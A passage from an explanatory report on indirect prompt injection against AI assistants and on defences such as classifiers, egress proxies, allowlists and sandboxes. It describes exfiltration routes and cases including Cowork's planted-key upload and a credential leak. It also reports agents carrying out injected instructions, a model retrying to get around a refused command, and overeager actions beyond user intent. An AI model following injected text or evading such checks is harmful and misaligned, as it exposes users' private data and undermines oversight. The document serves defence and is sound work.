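Most of what is public about ReLeak comes from Cato, which sells protection for AI systems and so benefits from alarming findings. Faisal quotes Cato as saying that "too little progress has been made". The flaws are almost certainly real, since Microsoft fixed all three, although two of the three catalogue entries were still empty placeholders when Cato published. It is less clear what the flaws show about Microsoft's progress. Cato's specialists directed AI agents that wrote test cases, analysed Copilot's refusals and adjusted the next attempts. A persistent automated search will find rarer failures than a person would, so Copilot may have become harder to attack despite the three new flaws, although attackers can automate their searches too.

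Microsoft's fixes for ReLeak run on its own servers, so customers don't need to install anything. The fixes block particular routes by which data can leave, and a new feature can open another. Google writes in a post about Workspace, its office software, that indirect prompt injection isn't the kind of problem "you 'solve' and move on" from.

### Evidence from outside the laboratory

ReLeak, ShadowLeak and EchoLeak have no known victims. Cato knew of no affected customers or real attacks when it published ReLeak, Radware had seen no exploitation of ShadowLeak, and Microsoft's statement on EchoLeak supports the same conclusion. The fake Postmark connector did copy real users' mail, but it didn't use prompt injection.

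Attempts at prompt injection are easy to find on the public web. In April 2026, Google and the security company Forcepoint published separate reports on injected instructions in web pages. Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for known forms of attack. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the archive collects two to three billion pages a month and that the search focused on sites such as blogs, forums and comment sections, excluding social media. *Fooling AI Agents*, from Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, also reports web-based injection in the wild.

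Google at first had difficulty finding actual prompt injection attempts on the web because its searches turned up many research papers, blog posts and security articles that quoted such instructions as examples. Most of the remaining cases seemed to be pranks or experiments by individual website owners, according to passages quoted in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*. Some pages tried to make a visiting agent delete all the files on its user's machine. Google considered one such example too simple to be likely to work, and found few signs of the more advanced methods that researchers had published.

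The number of pages in the malicious group grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. A page can cause a loss only if an agent reads it, follows the instruction and has access to something worth stealing or destroying, and a web archive can't show whether any of these conditions were met.

Google's search also can't show what arrives in people's mailboxes, which matters more for a personal assistant. An attacker who wants one person's mail has no reason to publish the text on a website. In October 2026 the email security company Sublime Security reported invoice-fraud emails that carried hidden text meant for email agents. These emails are closer to the threat in the meeting example than anything in Google's search, because criminals were sending them to mailboxes to make money. They are still only evidence of attempts, since hidden text in a message doesn't establish that an agent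 obeyed it or that anybody paid. Invoice fraud also aims at a payment rather than private data, so a sandbox that only stopped data from leaving might not prevent it.

The lack of confirmed thefts is limited evidence that none happened. According to Radware, a company that lost data through ShadowLeak would have found no trace of it in its own network records. The provider would have been much better placed to look for signs of theft.

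## How far can the model and its filters be trusted to resist?

The instructions in the stranger's invitation do harm only if the model follows them, and current models usually don't. Developers train models to resist such instructions, and add software that checks what the model reads and what it is about to do. These defences all depend on a model judging text correctly, so each sometimes fails.

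### Training, instructions and classifiers

Developers teach models to resist injection by attacking them. Google DeepMind (2025) had an automated attacker write injections aimed at sensitive information, then trained Gemini further on examples in which the right response ignores the planted instruction and does what the user asked. The company reports that this made attacks succeed less often without significantly affecting normal work. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI uses an automated attacker called GPT-Red in a similar way and also tries to preserve the model's performance on legitimate tasks. This matters because a model that ignored every instruction in an email would resist injection but be a poor assistant.

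The developer's standing instructions, or system prompt, can also tell the model how to treat outside text. Google's version for Gemini, called "security thought reinforcement", surrounds the content with reminders to stick to the user's task. Such instructions are easy to add, but their effect varies. OpenAI tested a policy on when the model should stop and ask the user. The tests simulated workplaces with email, messaging and sales software, where ambiguous instructions and complex permissions made mistakes likely. With the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unintended outcomes fell from 18.8% to 8.0%. For the newer GPT-6 Astra, which powered dots at their launch, the rate fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%. Astra leaked data in 4.3% of the relevant tests without the policy and 4.5% with it.

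An input classifier is a separate model that reads incoming text and flags anything that looks like an injected instruction. In the meeting example, it would check the result of the calendar search before the main model saw the stranger's description. Anthropic says a small, fast model can do this. The company accepts the delay this adds because a log may not reveal the attack afterwards. Once an injection has steered the agent into leaking data, the log shows a successful, authorised call.

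An action classifier checks a tool call before the model makes it. Claude Code's auto mode uses one to approve safer commands without asking the user. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that this classifier caught about 83% of overeager actions, meaning steps beyond what the user wanted, and blocked about 0.4% of benign commands. The 83% doesn't measure how many attacks the classifier stops, since an agent can be overeager without an attacker.

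Even a 0.4% false-positive rate can produce many false alarms. If one in a thousand commands is overeager, then out of 100,000 commands the classifier would stop 83 of the 100 overeager ones and about 400 harmless ones, so more than four in five blocks would be mistakes. A stricter setting might catch some of the remaining 17, but it would interrupt more legitimate work.

A block also has to hold when the agent tries to get around it. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar check called Auto-review. In a test that began just after Auto-review refused a command, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying something similar. Astra never did, though OpenAI cautions that this doesn't prove it will respect every restriction elsewhere.

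### How researchers measure resistance

The usual measure of resistance is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model carries out the injected instruction. AgentDojo, a benchmark that researchers at ETH Zurich and Invariant Labs released in 2024, made such tests easier to repeat. It contains 97 tasks, such as managing an email client or booking travel, and 629 security tests that combine these tasks with injections. It also measures whether the agent still completes the user's task, so a defence can't score well just by preventing the agent from doing its work.

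A fixed set of attacks shows how a model handles known methods, but an adaptive attacker observes how the defence responds and adjusts. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* argues that weak test attacks reveal little about how susceptible a system is. Google therefore uses software to optimise its injections, and tests each against many conversation histories because a real attacker wouldn't know what the user had discussed with the assistant. In tests, adaptive attacks have defeated many published filters, and SecurityBrief reports that Google found baseline defences much less effective against adaptive attacks than against basic ones.

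The main current benchmark is Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI), which the security company Gray Swan built with British and American government institutes and model developers. Its attacks come from Gray Swan's public competitions, in which people try to inject instructions into leading models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, which reports the model's safety tests, describes a version with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks meant to make the agent steal private data, destroy data, compromise a system or make a payment. Gray Swan selected attacks that worked well across several models. Anthropic's comparison leaves out models that the competitors targeted directly, because these tend to score worse on attacks tailored to them.

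The benchmark still needs frequent updates. TechFeed reports that Claude Opus 5 was first tested on 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, and attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time. Gray Swan then supplied nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, and the September card put the success rate against Opus 5 at 4.8%. The setup may have changed in other ways too, but a model's measured vulnerability can evidently more than double in a few weeks without the model getting any worse.

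### What the system cards report

The table gives the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds on the IPI benchmark, averaged across scenarios.

| Model | Success within 15 attempts | Published by |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.2% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% | OpenAI |

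The two companies' cards, published two days apart in September 2026, report tests with nearly the same number of attacks but different safeguards. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their injection-specific protections but left on the classifiers for cyber and biological misuse, which passed 23% of Fable 5.1's runs to an older Claude model. OpenAI's figure is for a version of Astra with safeguards enabled. Anthropic believes that Gray Swan tested other companies' models through their public services, which may include extra protection. The small gap between Astra and Gemini therefore means little, but the gap between Fable 5.1 and Sol is too large to dismiss.

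Google's card for Gemini 3 gave no absolute success rates, according to VentureBeat, so the Gemini result above comes from a competitor's document, although Gray Swan ran the test. Anthropic has released newer models since Fable 5.1. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next Fable model on 9 November.

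Resistance also depends on how the agent operates. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 4.1% of cases when it operated a computer through the screen, 0.3% when it wrote code and 0.0% when it called tools. An earlier model, Opus 4.6, showed a similar pattern. VentureBeat reports that it resisted all 200 attempts in one coding test, but that 17.8% of single attempts succeeded when it operated a screen without safeguards. An assistant that reads the calendar through a connector is closest to the tool-calling tests, and one that signs in to websites and clicks through them is closer to the screen tests, so this evidence suggests that the connector is safer for the same job.

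Some of the best results come from tests that resemble the model's training. On OpenAI's internal test of indirect injection, resistance rose from 96.23% to 99.79% between Sol and Astra, so failures became about 18 times rarer. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the improvement was only about threefold. The two tests count success differently, and OpenAI built its internal test on GPT-Red, the approach it also uses to train the model. Gray Swan's figure is probably the better guide to attacks that OpenAI didn't write.

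The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. The headline overstates the evidence. According to Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1, its browser attacks were first developed against Opus 4.7 and still succeed against more recent models without additional safeguards. Zero successful attacks in a test like this shows that a protected product can withstand known attacks, but a determined attacker would look for new ones.

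### From one attempt to many

In May 2026 Anthropic reported that attacks on Opus 4.7 succeeded roughly 0.1% of the time with a single attempt and around 5–6% of the time with 100 adaptive attempts. These figures aren't comparable with the table above because they come from Gray Swan's older Agent Red Teaming benchmark, which the IPI benchmark replaced after Claude models had come close to the best possible score.

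If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, at least one of 100 attempts will succeed about 9.5% of the time (1 − 0.999^100). The measured 5–6% is lower, which might suggest that repeated attempts help the attacker less than they would if they were independent.

Rounding alone could explain the difference. A rate reported as 0.1% could be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.15%, which gives a 4.9% to 13.9% chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts. A true rate just above 0.05% would produce the measured result exactly.

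Repeated attacks are rarely independent, so the risk from many attempts can't be calculated from the single-attempt success rate alone. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives attack success rates against that older model of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. Independent attempts would have succeeded about 38% of the time after ten and 99% after 100. The likely reason for the difference is that some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. If attacks always succeeded in 5% of scenarios and never in the rest, the success rate would stay at 5% however many attempts were made. An attacker who learns from each failure has the opposite effect, pushing the success rate above what independent attempts would give.

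Real attackers are in some ways at a disadvantage compared with the ones in these tests. Anthropic points out that they usually don't know how the target has set up its agent, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. But instead of trying the same person again, they can send one email to thousands of people, and they can choose the email that works best. A low average success rate over many attacks can hide one like the ShadowLeak email, which apparently worked half the time in OpenAI's test.

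The same rate can also look very different to a user and to a provider. Suppose each user receives ten hostile emails a year and the assistant obeys 0.1% of them. Each user then has about a 1% chance of an incident a year, which many people would accept for a useful assistant, but a provider with a million such users should expect about 10,000 incidents a year.

### When the request comes from the user

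All these tests hide the instruction in outside content. In Anthropic's February 2026 exercise, a deceived employee pasted the instruction into Claude Code, which sent off the cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs. The researcher's email had looked like ordinary collaboration, and most of the pasted prompt was routine setup.

The earlier defences would have done little against this attack. Training teaches a model to ignore orders in third-party content and to follow its user, and this order came from the user. An input classifier that inspects tool results would have found nothing, because the text didn't arrive through a tool. A classifier that looks for actions beyond the user's request would have found no mismatch, because the request included the action. The employee hadn't intended to give away any credentials, but the software had access only to what the employee had typed. Anthropic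 says that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same.

The 24 successes don't mean that such attacks work 96% of the time, because the runs repeated one prompt, which its author had written to succeed, and the exercise involved deceiving only one employee. The exercise does show that a low injection rate is a poor guide to how well a model resists this kind of attack. Anthropic's card for Opus 5.5 supports this, since the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test yet refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared.

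A model could refuse every request to send a credential, but developers sometimes have good reasons to make such requests. Personal assistants have the same problem with private data. Users regularly ask them to send a passport number to a travel agent or a medical letter to an insurer, and a user fooled by a fraudster's email will make the request in the same words.

After the exercise, staff shared the working prompt on Anthropic's internal Slack to discuss it, and somebody pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack. Previously a person had needed to paste the prompt, but agents might now pick it up by themselves. Anthropic added a distinctive string of text to the thread so that it would notice if one did.

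### Is 95% a failing grade?

Companies sell filters, often called "guardrails", that they say catch about 95% of attacks. Willison is "deeply suspicious" of these products and writes that in web application security, 95% is "very much a failing grade". An attacker can keep trying until one attack gets through, and that one may be enough to empty a mailbox.

That standard is reasonable for databases, but Willison himself says that prompt injection has no comparably reliable fix. The Decoder reports that OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved. Rejecting every imperfect filter would therefore mean either running the assistant with no filter or removing part of the lethal trifecta. Willison advises people who combine tools themselves to remove part of the trifecta, but that is difficult for an email assistant.

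Layered defenses are meant to make an attack get past every layer. Anthropic checks the data coming into the model and the actions going out, and says an attack would have to defeat both checks independently. If each check missed 5% of attacks and their failures were unrelated, 0.25% of attacks would get past both. Google says layers also force attackers to use methods that are easier to identify or take more resources.

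Failures are often related, however. An email that looks like a normal business request may fool the input classifier, the model and the action classifier for the same reason, and the February exercise got past defences that all relied on the user's intent. Added safeguards have shown a real but uneven benefit in tests. A later VentureBeat article reports that they cut the success rate of single attacks on Opus 4.8 in a coding environment from 7.03% to 2.09%, a reduction of about 70%. For Opus 4.6 operating a screen, they cut the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%, a reduction of about 27%. The models and tasks differ, but the second result supports Willison because the safeguards did much less against an attacker who could keep trying.

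Anthropic agrees with him more than readers might expect from its numbers. It writes that protection in the model "will never be 100% effective" and can't stand alone, and it describes auto mode as one layer inside a sandbox rather than a substitute for one. They still disagree about whether a partial filter is worth having. It probably is, because a filter that stops 95% of attacks leaves a twentieth as many incidents, provided attackers don't adapt and users don't respond by connecting more accounts.

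What the agent can do determines whether the remaining incidents are tolerable. If an injected instruction moves an appointment, the user can move it back, so a filter that occasionally fails may be good enough. But if the agent leaks a password-reset link, an attacker can take over another of the user's accounts within minutes. No attack success rate in the published tests is low enough to justify relying on a filter alone to prevent that.

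## How can private data leave, and what does restricting the network achieve?

When an injected instruction gets past the model and its filters, the attacker still needs a way to get the data out. Willison considers the ability to send data out generally the easiest part of the lethal trifecta to remove. But an assistant can send data out in many ways, and several of them don't use the sandbox's network connection.

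### The ways out

A URL can carry data as well as identify a page. For example, the URL of a search results page usually contains the search terms. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that websites commonly log the URLs visitors request. If an attacker tricks a model into opening a URL that includes a private detail, the attacker can read the detail in the site's log. The ShadowLeak attack took names and addresses from a mailbox this way.

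Private data can often leak without anyone clicking a link. An app that displays the assistant's answer may load the images in it automatically, as happened in EchoLeak. Chat services such as Slack and Discord also fetch the links people post, to show each page's title and a picture. Willison (2024) pointed out in *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks* that a chatbot could leak private data through this feature just by posting a link. Apps that post to Slack can turn the previews off for their own messages. The security company PromptArmor has since warned of the same risk for people who talk to a personal agent through a messaging app.

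Leaks through web requests are hard to spot in the conversation because the data travels in the request and need not appear in the agent's answer. *Silent Egress* (2026) tested an agent that previews web addresses automatically, and found that an attacker could make it send out data about 89% of the time while its answer to the user looked harmless. Safety checks that examined only the answer missed 95% of the successful attacks. These results come from a single local test setup, so they don't show how often commercial assistants would fail.

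Many legitimate websites use redirects, which forward a visitor from one address to another. A safety check that looks only at the first address can therefore approve a request that ends up on an attacker's site.

Code in a sandbox can leak data through the website names it looks up, even if it never connects to a website. Before connecting to a site, a computer looks up the site's numerical address using the domain name system (DNS). The query contains the site's name, so any data the code has put in that name may reach a server run by the domain's owner.

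Private data can also leave through allowlisted services that let people upload files, fill in forms or share documents, and through the agent's own tools. The agent can email private data to someone, add a guest to an appointment, or write a note in an event description that every attendee can read.

These exits differ in which computer makes the outgoing request, and this determines whether a network block around the agent's code can stop it.

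| Exit | What makes the request | Does closing the sandbox's network stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| A web address containing data | The agent's code, or a browsing tool | Only if the code or tool runs inside the sandbox |
| An image in the answer | The user's browser or app | No |
| A link preview | Usually the chat service | No |
| A redirect | Whatever opened the first address | Only if that program runs inside the sandbox |
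| A name lookup | The sandbox's lookup service | Only if the block covers lookups too |
| A service on an allowlist | The agent's code | Yes, but the agent loses the service |
| A mail or calendar tool | The connector, then the mail provider | Usually not |

Mail and calendar tools can still send private data out when the sandbox's network is blocked, because the mail provider delivers the message from its own servers. The request to the provider may not pass through the sandbox's filter either. In Claude Cowork, for example, local connectors run on the user's computer outside the virtual machine, and remote ones run on other people's servers.

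### Refusing everything by default

Egress control normally starts with default denial, which blocks every outgoing request unless a rule permits it. Vercel's *Sandbox firewall*, the documentation for a commercial service that runs untrusted code, describes three settings: unrestricted access, no access, and a list of permitted destinations. Unrestricted access is the default, so customers have to turn on default denial themselves. The no-access setting also blocks domain name lookups.

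Such blocks have failed in practice. *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* (Tuttle, 2026) lists some causes, including a lookup service that remained available in an otherwise disconnected environment and an empty allowlist that let all traffic through. In Vercel's own product, by contrast, an empty allowlist blocks all traffic. One of the ReLeak flaws also let data out of a Microsoft environment that was supposed to have no network traffic. Operators who rely on a block should therefore test it, including whether lookups can get through.

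For the meeting briefing, suppose the stranger's description contains an instruction and the model follows it. The assistant writes a short program to turn its mail search results into a table. Denying network access by default stops the program from uploading the emails without interfering with its work, which needs no network. But the program returns its table to the harness, which continues to call tools. Data can still leave through images in the answer, link previews, web tools outside the sandbox, and mail and calendar tools.

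Many other jobs need the network. Tuttle recommends making access temporary, for instance by letting an agent install software during a trusted setup stage and closing the connection before any untrusted code runs. A harness could handle the briefing similarly, letting the assistant look up the stranger's company on the web first, then removing web access before it opens the user's mail. The assistant might still pick up a planted instruction from a web page in the first stage, but it couldn't use the web to send out the mail it read later. This only works if the harness can separate the stages in advance, and an assistant that finds an unfamiliar name in an old email may well need to go back to the web.

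### How a proxy enforces an allowlist

An outgoing proxy is a program that all of a sandbox's traffic has to pass through. It is safest outside the sandbox, where the agent's code can't switch it off. Vercel runs its firewall on the host machine and redirects outgoing connections and name lookups through it, so programs in the sandbox need no special settings and can't opt out.

When a program tries to contact a website, it first looks up the site's name, and the firewall checks that name against the allowlist. The program then starts an encrypted connection, whose opening message contains the site's name unencrypted. The firewall checks this name against the allowlist too, and checks the IP address against any permitted or forbidden ranges. If both are allowed, it forwards the connection without decrypting it.

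This method protects the privacy of permitted traffic, but the firewall can check only the site name the program supplies, not the page, account or action involved. Several websites can share the same servers, and Vercel acknowledges that a request may in some cases reach a different site from the one on the list. It recommends permitting narrow, single-purpose names whose servers host nothing else. Rules based on IP addresses are looser still, because traffic to a permitted range skips the name check. If a policy contains only such rules, name lookups are unrestricted too.

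For closer control, the proxy has to decrypt the traffic. Vercel creates a unique certificate for each sandbox, which the programs inside accept as proof that they have reached the right site. The firewall can then read each request, check its page, method and other details, and open a new encrypted connection to the real site. An operator could, for example, allow only uploads to one folder. But a rule that selects certain requests doesn't block the others, so the operator has to add a final rule that rejects whatever the earlier ones didn't cover.

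A network-level allowlist handles ordinary redirects better than a check on the first address alone, because the redirected program has to open a second connection, which the firewall also checks. The firewall can't block the second address if a permitted server fetches it on the program's behalf, as the Microsoft Teams service did in EchoLeak, because the only connection passing through the firewall is to the permitted server.

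In the meeting example, an allowlist might contain the mail provider and the company that runs the model. The stranger's instruction then couldn't make the agent's code upload anything to the stranger's server, but it might still make a separate web tool do so. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Top 6 Claude Cowork Security Risks to Watch*, Cowork's web search and web fetch tools bypass its network egress controls entirely, which Anthropic's documentation mentions but users can easily miss. The alliance advises disabling web search unless the user explicitly needs it. An operator therefore has to find out which tools a network setting covers before relying on it.

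### The Claude Cowork case

In January 2026, two days after Anthropic released a preview of Claude Cowork, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed how an attacker could steal files from the folder the user had selected for Cowork. The attack worked without escaping the virtual machine or connecting to a forbidden site.

The attack began with a malicious file in the user's folder. The file contained hidden instructions and the API key for the attacker's own Anthropic account. An API key is a credential that programs use to access an online service. Claude followed the instructions and read other files in the folder. It then used the attacker's key to upload them through Anthropic's file storage service, which put them in the attacker's account.

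Cowork's proxy checked the upload's destination, which was Anthropic's own address. That address was on the allowlist because Cowork can't work without it. Anthropic writes that "the sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated". Each component did what its designers intended, much as in Hardy's account of the overwritten billing file.

Anthropic now suggests thinking of each allowlist entry as a "capability grant", meaning permission to use every function the address offers. It had thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations, but in this case an entry that let Claude contact its own model also let it upload files to any Anthropic account.

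Anthropic presents the case as a risk it had missed. However, Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026) reports that researchers first found the weakness in Claude Code in October 2025, and quotes PromptArmor as saying that Anthropic acknowledged it without fixing it. The two accounts may be compatible if Anthropic knew of the flaw but underestimated it. The known weakness in Claude Code, a tool for programmers, then reached Cowork, whose intended users have much less technical knowledge. Anthropic had advised users not to give Cowork access to sensitive local files, but that is hard to avoid with a product meant for everyday office work.

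Allowlists have failed in similar ways elsewhere. Superhuman's mail assistant could load images from a Google domain that also hosts Google Forms. According to Willison, an instruction injected in one email made the assistant submit the contents of dozens of other emails, including financial, legal and medical messages, to an attacker's form. Superhuman fixed the problem. Salesforce's list of permitted image sites still included a domain whose registration had expired. Researchers registered the domain and received data about sales leads from Salesforce's agent. Salesforce corrected the list and added a check on the links its agent can produce.

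These cases suggest that a short allowlist isn't necessarily safe. Reviewers who checked only whether the owner was trustworthy would probably approve Anthropic's own address and a Google domain. It would be more useful to check what a stranger with an account at the service could receive through it, and to check again when the service adds features or a domain changes owners. Few customers could determine this with confidence for a large service such as Google's.

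### Checking whose credential a request carries

Anthropic kept its address on the allowlist but added a second proxy, which now intercepts Cowork's traffic to Anthropic and passes only requests that carry the token issued to that virtual machine for the session. The proxy therefore rejects requests that use a key an attacker has planted in a file. It also blocks settings that would make Anthropic's servers fetch data from elsewhere, which prevents the kind of relay used in EchoLeak.

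The new proxy sits inside the virtual machine, whereas Vercel keeps its firewall outside. Anthropic's reason is that its servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from one sent by any other customer's program. An upload with the attacker's key looks like the attacker legitimately using their own account. The information needed to tell that the upload came from someone else's files is available only inside the virtual machine.

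At other companies, a program in the sandbox sends its request without a credential, and the proxy adds one on the way out. Cloudflare (2026) says that each sandbox can have a different credential and that "no token is ever passed into the sandbox". Vercel's firewall rules can also replace a credential that a request already carries, which would overwrite an attacker's key if the rule covered that request. Requests outside the rule pass through unchanged, so Vercel tells operators who rely on such a rule as a safeguard to apply it to every request for that site.

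A proxy that supplies credentials must restrict where it sends them. SC Media's *Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026) reports a flaw in Docker Sandboxes, a tool for running coding agents. When a developer approved a third-party add-on, Docker recorded which sites could receive the developer's keys, but it didn't check those sites again on later runs. A malicious update to the add-on could redirect requests to an attacker's server, and Docker would attach the key without asking again or showing this in the logs. The flaw affected keys for 13 services, including OpenAI, GitHub and Anthropic, until Docker fixed it on 30 November 2026. Developers who used the affected versions should update, review their earlier approvals and replace their keys if they see anything suspicious.

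In the meeting example, a credential check would stop the assistant from uploading private mail to the stranger's account at a permitted storage service, but only if the check covers that service. Anthropic's check covers only traffic to Anthropic. A credential check also wouldn't stop the assistant from emailing the private mail to the stranger, because the mail tool would send it with the user's own valid token.

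### Fetching only addresses that are already public

Allowlists suit a program that needs three or four services but are less suitable for an assistant that reads the web, because people visit far too many sites to list. OpenAI adds that an overly strict list causes frequent warnings, which can train people to click through them without thinking.

In January 2026 OpenAI described a different rule for ChatGPT. An independent crawler, a program that explores the web as a search engine does, records the addresses of public pages without access to conversations, accounts or personal data. Before an agent opens an address automatically, OpenAI's software checks whether the crawler has already recorded that exact address. If it has, the agent can load the page or image. If it hasn't, the software either tells the agent to try another website or warns the user that the link is unverified and may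 contain information from the conversation.

The rule works because the crawler is very unlikely to have already seen an address that the model has just composed with a line from the user's mail in it. The software checks the whole address, not just the domain, so a site's good reputation doesn't help an attacker.

OpenAI had tried simpler protections. The security blog Embrace The Red, whose author had reported this kind of leak to the company in early 2023, recounts in *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* that OpenAI added a first check that December but left it out of some of its apps. A later rule stopped ChatGPT from adding data to addresses, but Radware's researchers found a way around it, which OpenAI patched in mid-December 2025, according to eWeek's *A ‘Zombie’ AI Attack Shows How ChatGPT Can Leak Your Secrets*. Embrace The Red calls the crawler-based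 check a significant improvement but warns that small leaks remain possible, and that the check protects users only in products whose developers remember to apply it.

Anthropic's web fetch tool for Claude uses a related rule, based on where the address came from in the conversation. Claude could open addresses that the user had typed or that its search tool had returned, but not ones it had made up. It could also follow links in pages it had already fetched, and Ayush Paul exploited this with a specially built website to extract a user's name, home city and employer from Claude's memories of earlier chats. Willison reported in July 2026 that Anthropic had fixed this by no longer letting the tool follow such links. OpenAI's rule is less exposed to this problem because the crawler must have found a link independently, even if the link appears on a page the agent has read.

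The public-address rule may restrict personal assistants more than web researchers. A mailbox contains many links made for one person, such as links to booking confirmations, shared documents and video calls. A crawler that sees only public pages shouldn't have any of these on record. In the meeting example, the assistant could open the home page of the stranger's company without a warning, but it would probably have to ask before opening the agenda the stranger had shared privately.

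The rule would stop the assistant from quietly opening a web address that contains private mail. OpenAI promises only to prevent this kind of leak and doesn't guarantee that a page's contents are trustworthy. A public page can still carry an injected instruction that directs the assistant to use its mail or calendar tools, which don't need to open a web address.

### ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode

ChatGPT's optional Lockdown Mode closes many of these exits at once. OpenAI launched it on 13 February 2026 for organisations' accounts, including the enterprise, education and healthcare plans, and extended it to personal and small business accounts on 4 June (*Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, 2026). OpenAI designed it for people such as executives and security staff at prominent organisations, and said at launch that most users didn't need it.

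In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT can browse only saved copies of web pages, so browsing sends no live requests outside OpenAI's network. Results may be out of date or missing. ChatGPT also may not show images in ordinary answers or retrieve them from the web. According to OpenAI's help page, *Lockdown Mode*, deep research and agent mode are also unavailable, ChatGPT can't download files for analysis, and users can't give network access to code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing workspace.

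The mode doesn't change memory, file uploads, image generation or conversation sharing. It also doesn't affect network access in Codex, so a developer who turns it on still has to configure Codex separately.

On personal and small business accounts, the mode blocks live access to outside services, and actions that change data in connected apps, where these conflict with its protections. In organisations, administrators decide which apps and actions remain available, and the mode doesn't automatically disable them all. OpenAI ranks app actions by risk to help administrators choose.

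Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, welcomed the mode because its limits are deterministic, meaning that fixed rules enforce them and no AI system has to judge whether a request is dangerous. A cleverly worded email therefore can't override them. Willison also infers that ChatGPT's default settings don't offer robust protection against a determined attacker. That inference seems fair, because users would have little reason to give up live browsing if the default settings reliably prevented such leaks.

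OpenAI doesn't guarantee that Lockdown Mode prevents exfiltration. It says enabled apps, unforeseen combinations of features and newly discovered techniques may still pose a risk. Injected instructions can still reach the model through a saved web page or an uploaded file and make its answers wrong. Users with personal accounts can also turn the mode off for a single chat. This is convenient when they need a blocked feature, but a fraudster could try to persuade them to do it.

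On a personal account, Lockdown Mode would probably prevent ChatGPT from sending the meeting briefing, and perhaps from searching the live mailbox. The user could upload the invitation and a few relevant emails, ask for a draft and send it from their own mail program. Working this way closes almost every exit in the table, but it also removes most of what makes the assistant useful. Sending the draft by hand is safer only if the user reads it first. In a company whose administrator has allowed the mail app to send messages, the assistant could still do the whole job, and the stranger's instruction could still make it put private correspondence in the briefing.

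## Where should the agent's code run, and where should its credentials be kept?

Network limits restrict where a program the assistant writes for the briefing can send the user's emails, but not what the program can read or change on the machine it runs on, which may also hold the user's documents and passwords. Designers therefore have to decide how far to separate the program from that machine, and where to keep the tokens that give access to the user's accounts.

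### From process rules to virtual machines

A program must use a system call, which is a request to the kernel, to open a file or a network connection. The main isolation methods differ in which kernel handles these requests.

The lightest method leaves the program on the ordinary system and makes the kernel refuse some of its requests. macOS includes Seatbelt for this, and Linux users can install bubblewrap. The operator lists the folders that the program may read or write, and a proxy outside the sandbox handles its network traffic. The same rules apply to any programs that the first one starts, which is the reason NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* gives for enforcing limits in the operating system. A harness can inspect a command before running it but can't control what the command then starts, and attackers often reach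 a restricted tool through a permitted one.

These process rules need little setup, but the program still shares a kernel with everything else on the machine, so it could escape through a flaw in that kernel.

A container gives the program its own view of the files, running processes and network, but an ordinary container shares the host's kernel. gVisor adds a layer that handles most system calls itself, so malicious code would first have to exploit a flaw in gVisor, and would then have only limited access to the host's kernel. This slows programs down somewhat. Perot and Chen (2026), in *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)*, ran OpenClaw and two similar assistants in separate gVisor sandboxes, with the language models and a chat server in sandboxes of their own. They showed that such assistants can work under gVisor, but didn't test how well the assistants withstand an attack.

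A virtual machine has its own kernel, and a program called a hypervisor controls its access to the real hardware. Code that takes over that kernel still has to get past the hypervisor to reach the host. NVIDIA ranks virtual machines above gVisor, and gVisor above methods that fully share the host's kernel. Anthropic's deployment guide is more cautious, noting that a virtual machine is only as secure as its hypervisor and the code that simulates its devices.

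Docker Sandboxes run code in small virtual machines, but The Hacker News' *Critical Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious Guest Code Read and Modify macOS* (2026) describes a flaw that let code inside the sandbox read and change files on the Mac outside the shared folder. Docker fixed the flaw in version 0.42.0, and nobody had reported an attack using it.

| Method | Shared with the host | What it stops | Main cost |
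|---|---|---|---|
| Process rules (Seatbelt, bubblewrap) | The kernel, and any files the rules leave open | Access to forbidden files and sites, including by programs started later | Little setup or delay, but a kernel flaw can defeat it |
| Container with gVisor | The kernel, behind gVisor's layer, and any folders the operator adds | Most direct attacks on the host's kernel | Slower programs |
| Virtual machine | Hardware, through the hypervisor, and any folders the operator adds | A flaw in the inner kernel from directly exposing the host | Memory, disk space and starting time; the host's security software can't see inside |

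Virtual machines vary widely in overhead. Firecracker, a stripped-down virtual machine for servers, can start in under 125 milliseconds and adds less than 5 MiB of memory, according to Anthropic's guide. NVIDIA notes that the overhead is often modest compared with that of calling the language model.

### Three products, three boundaries

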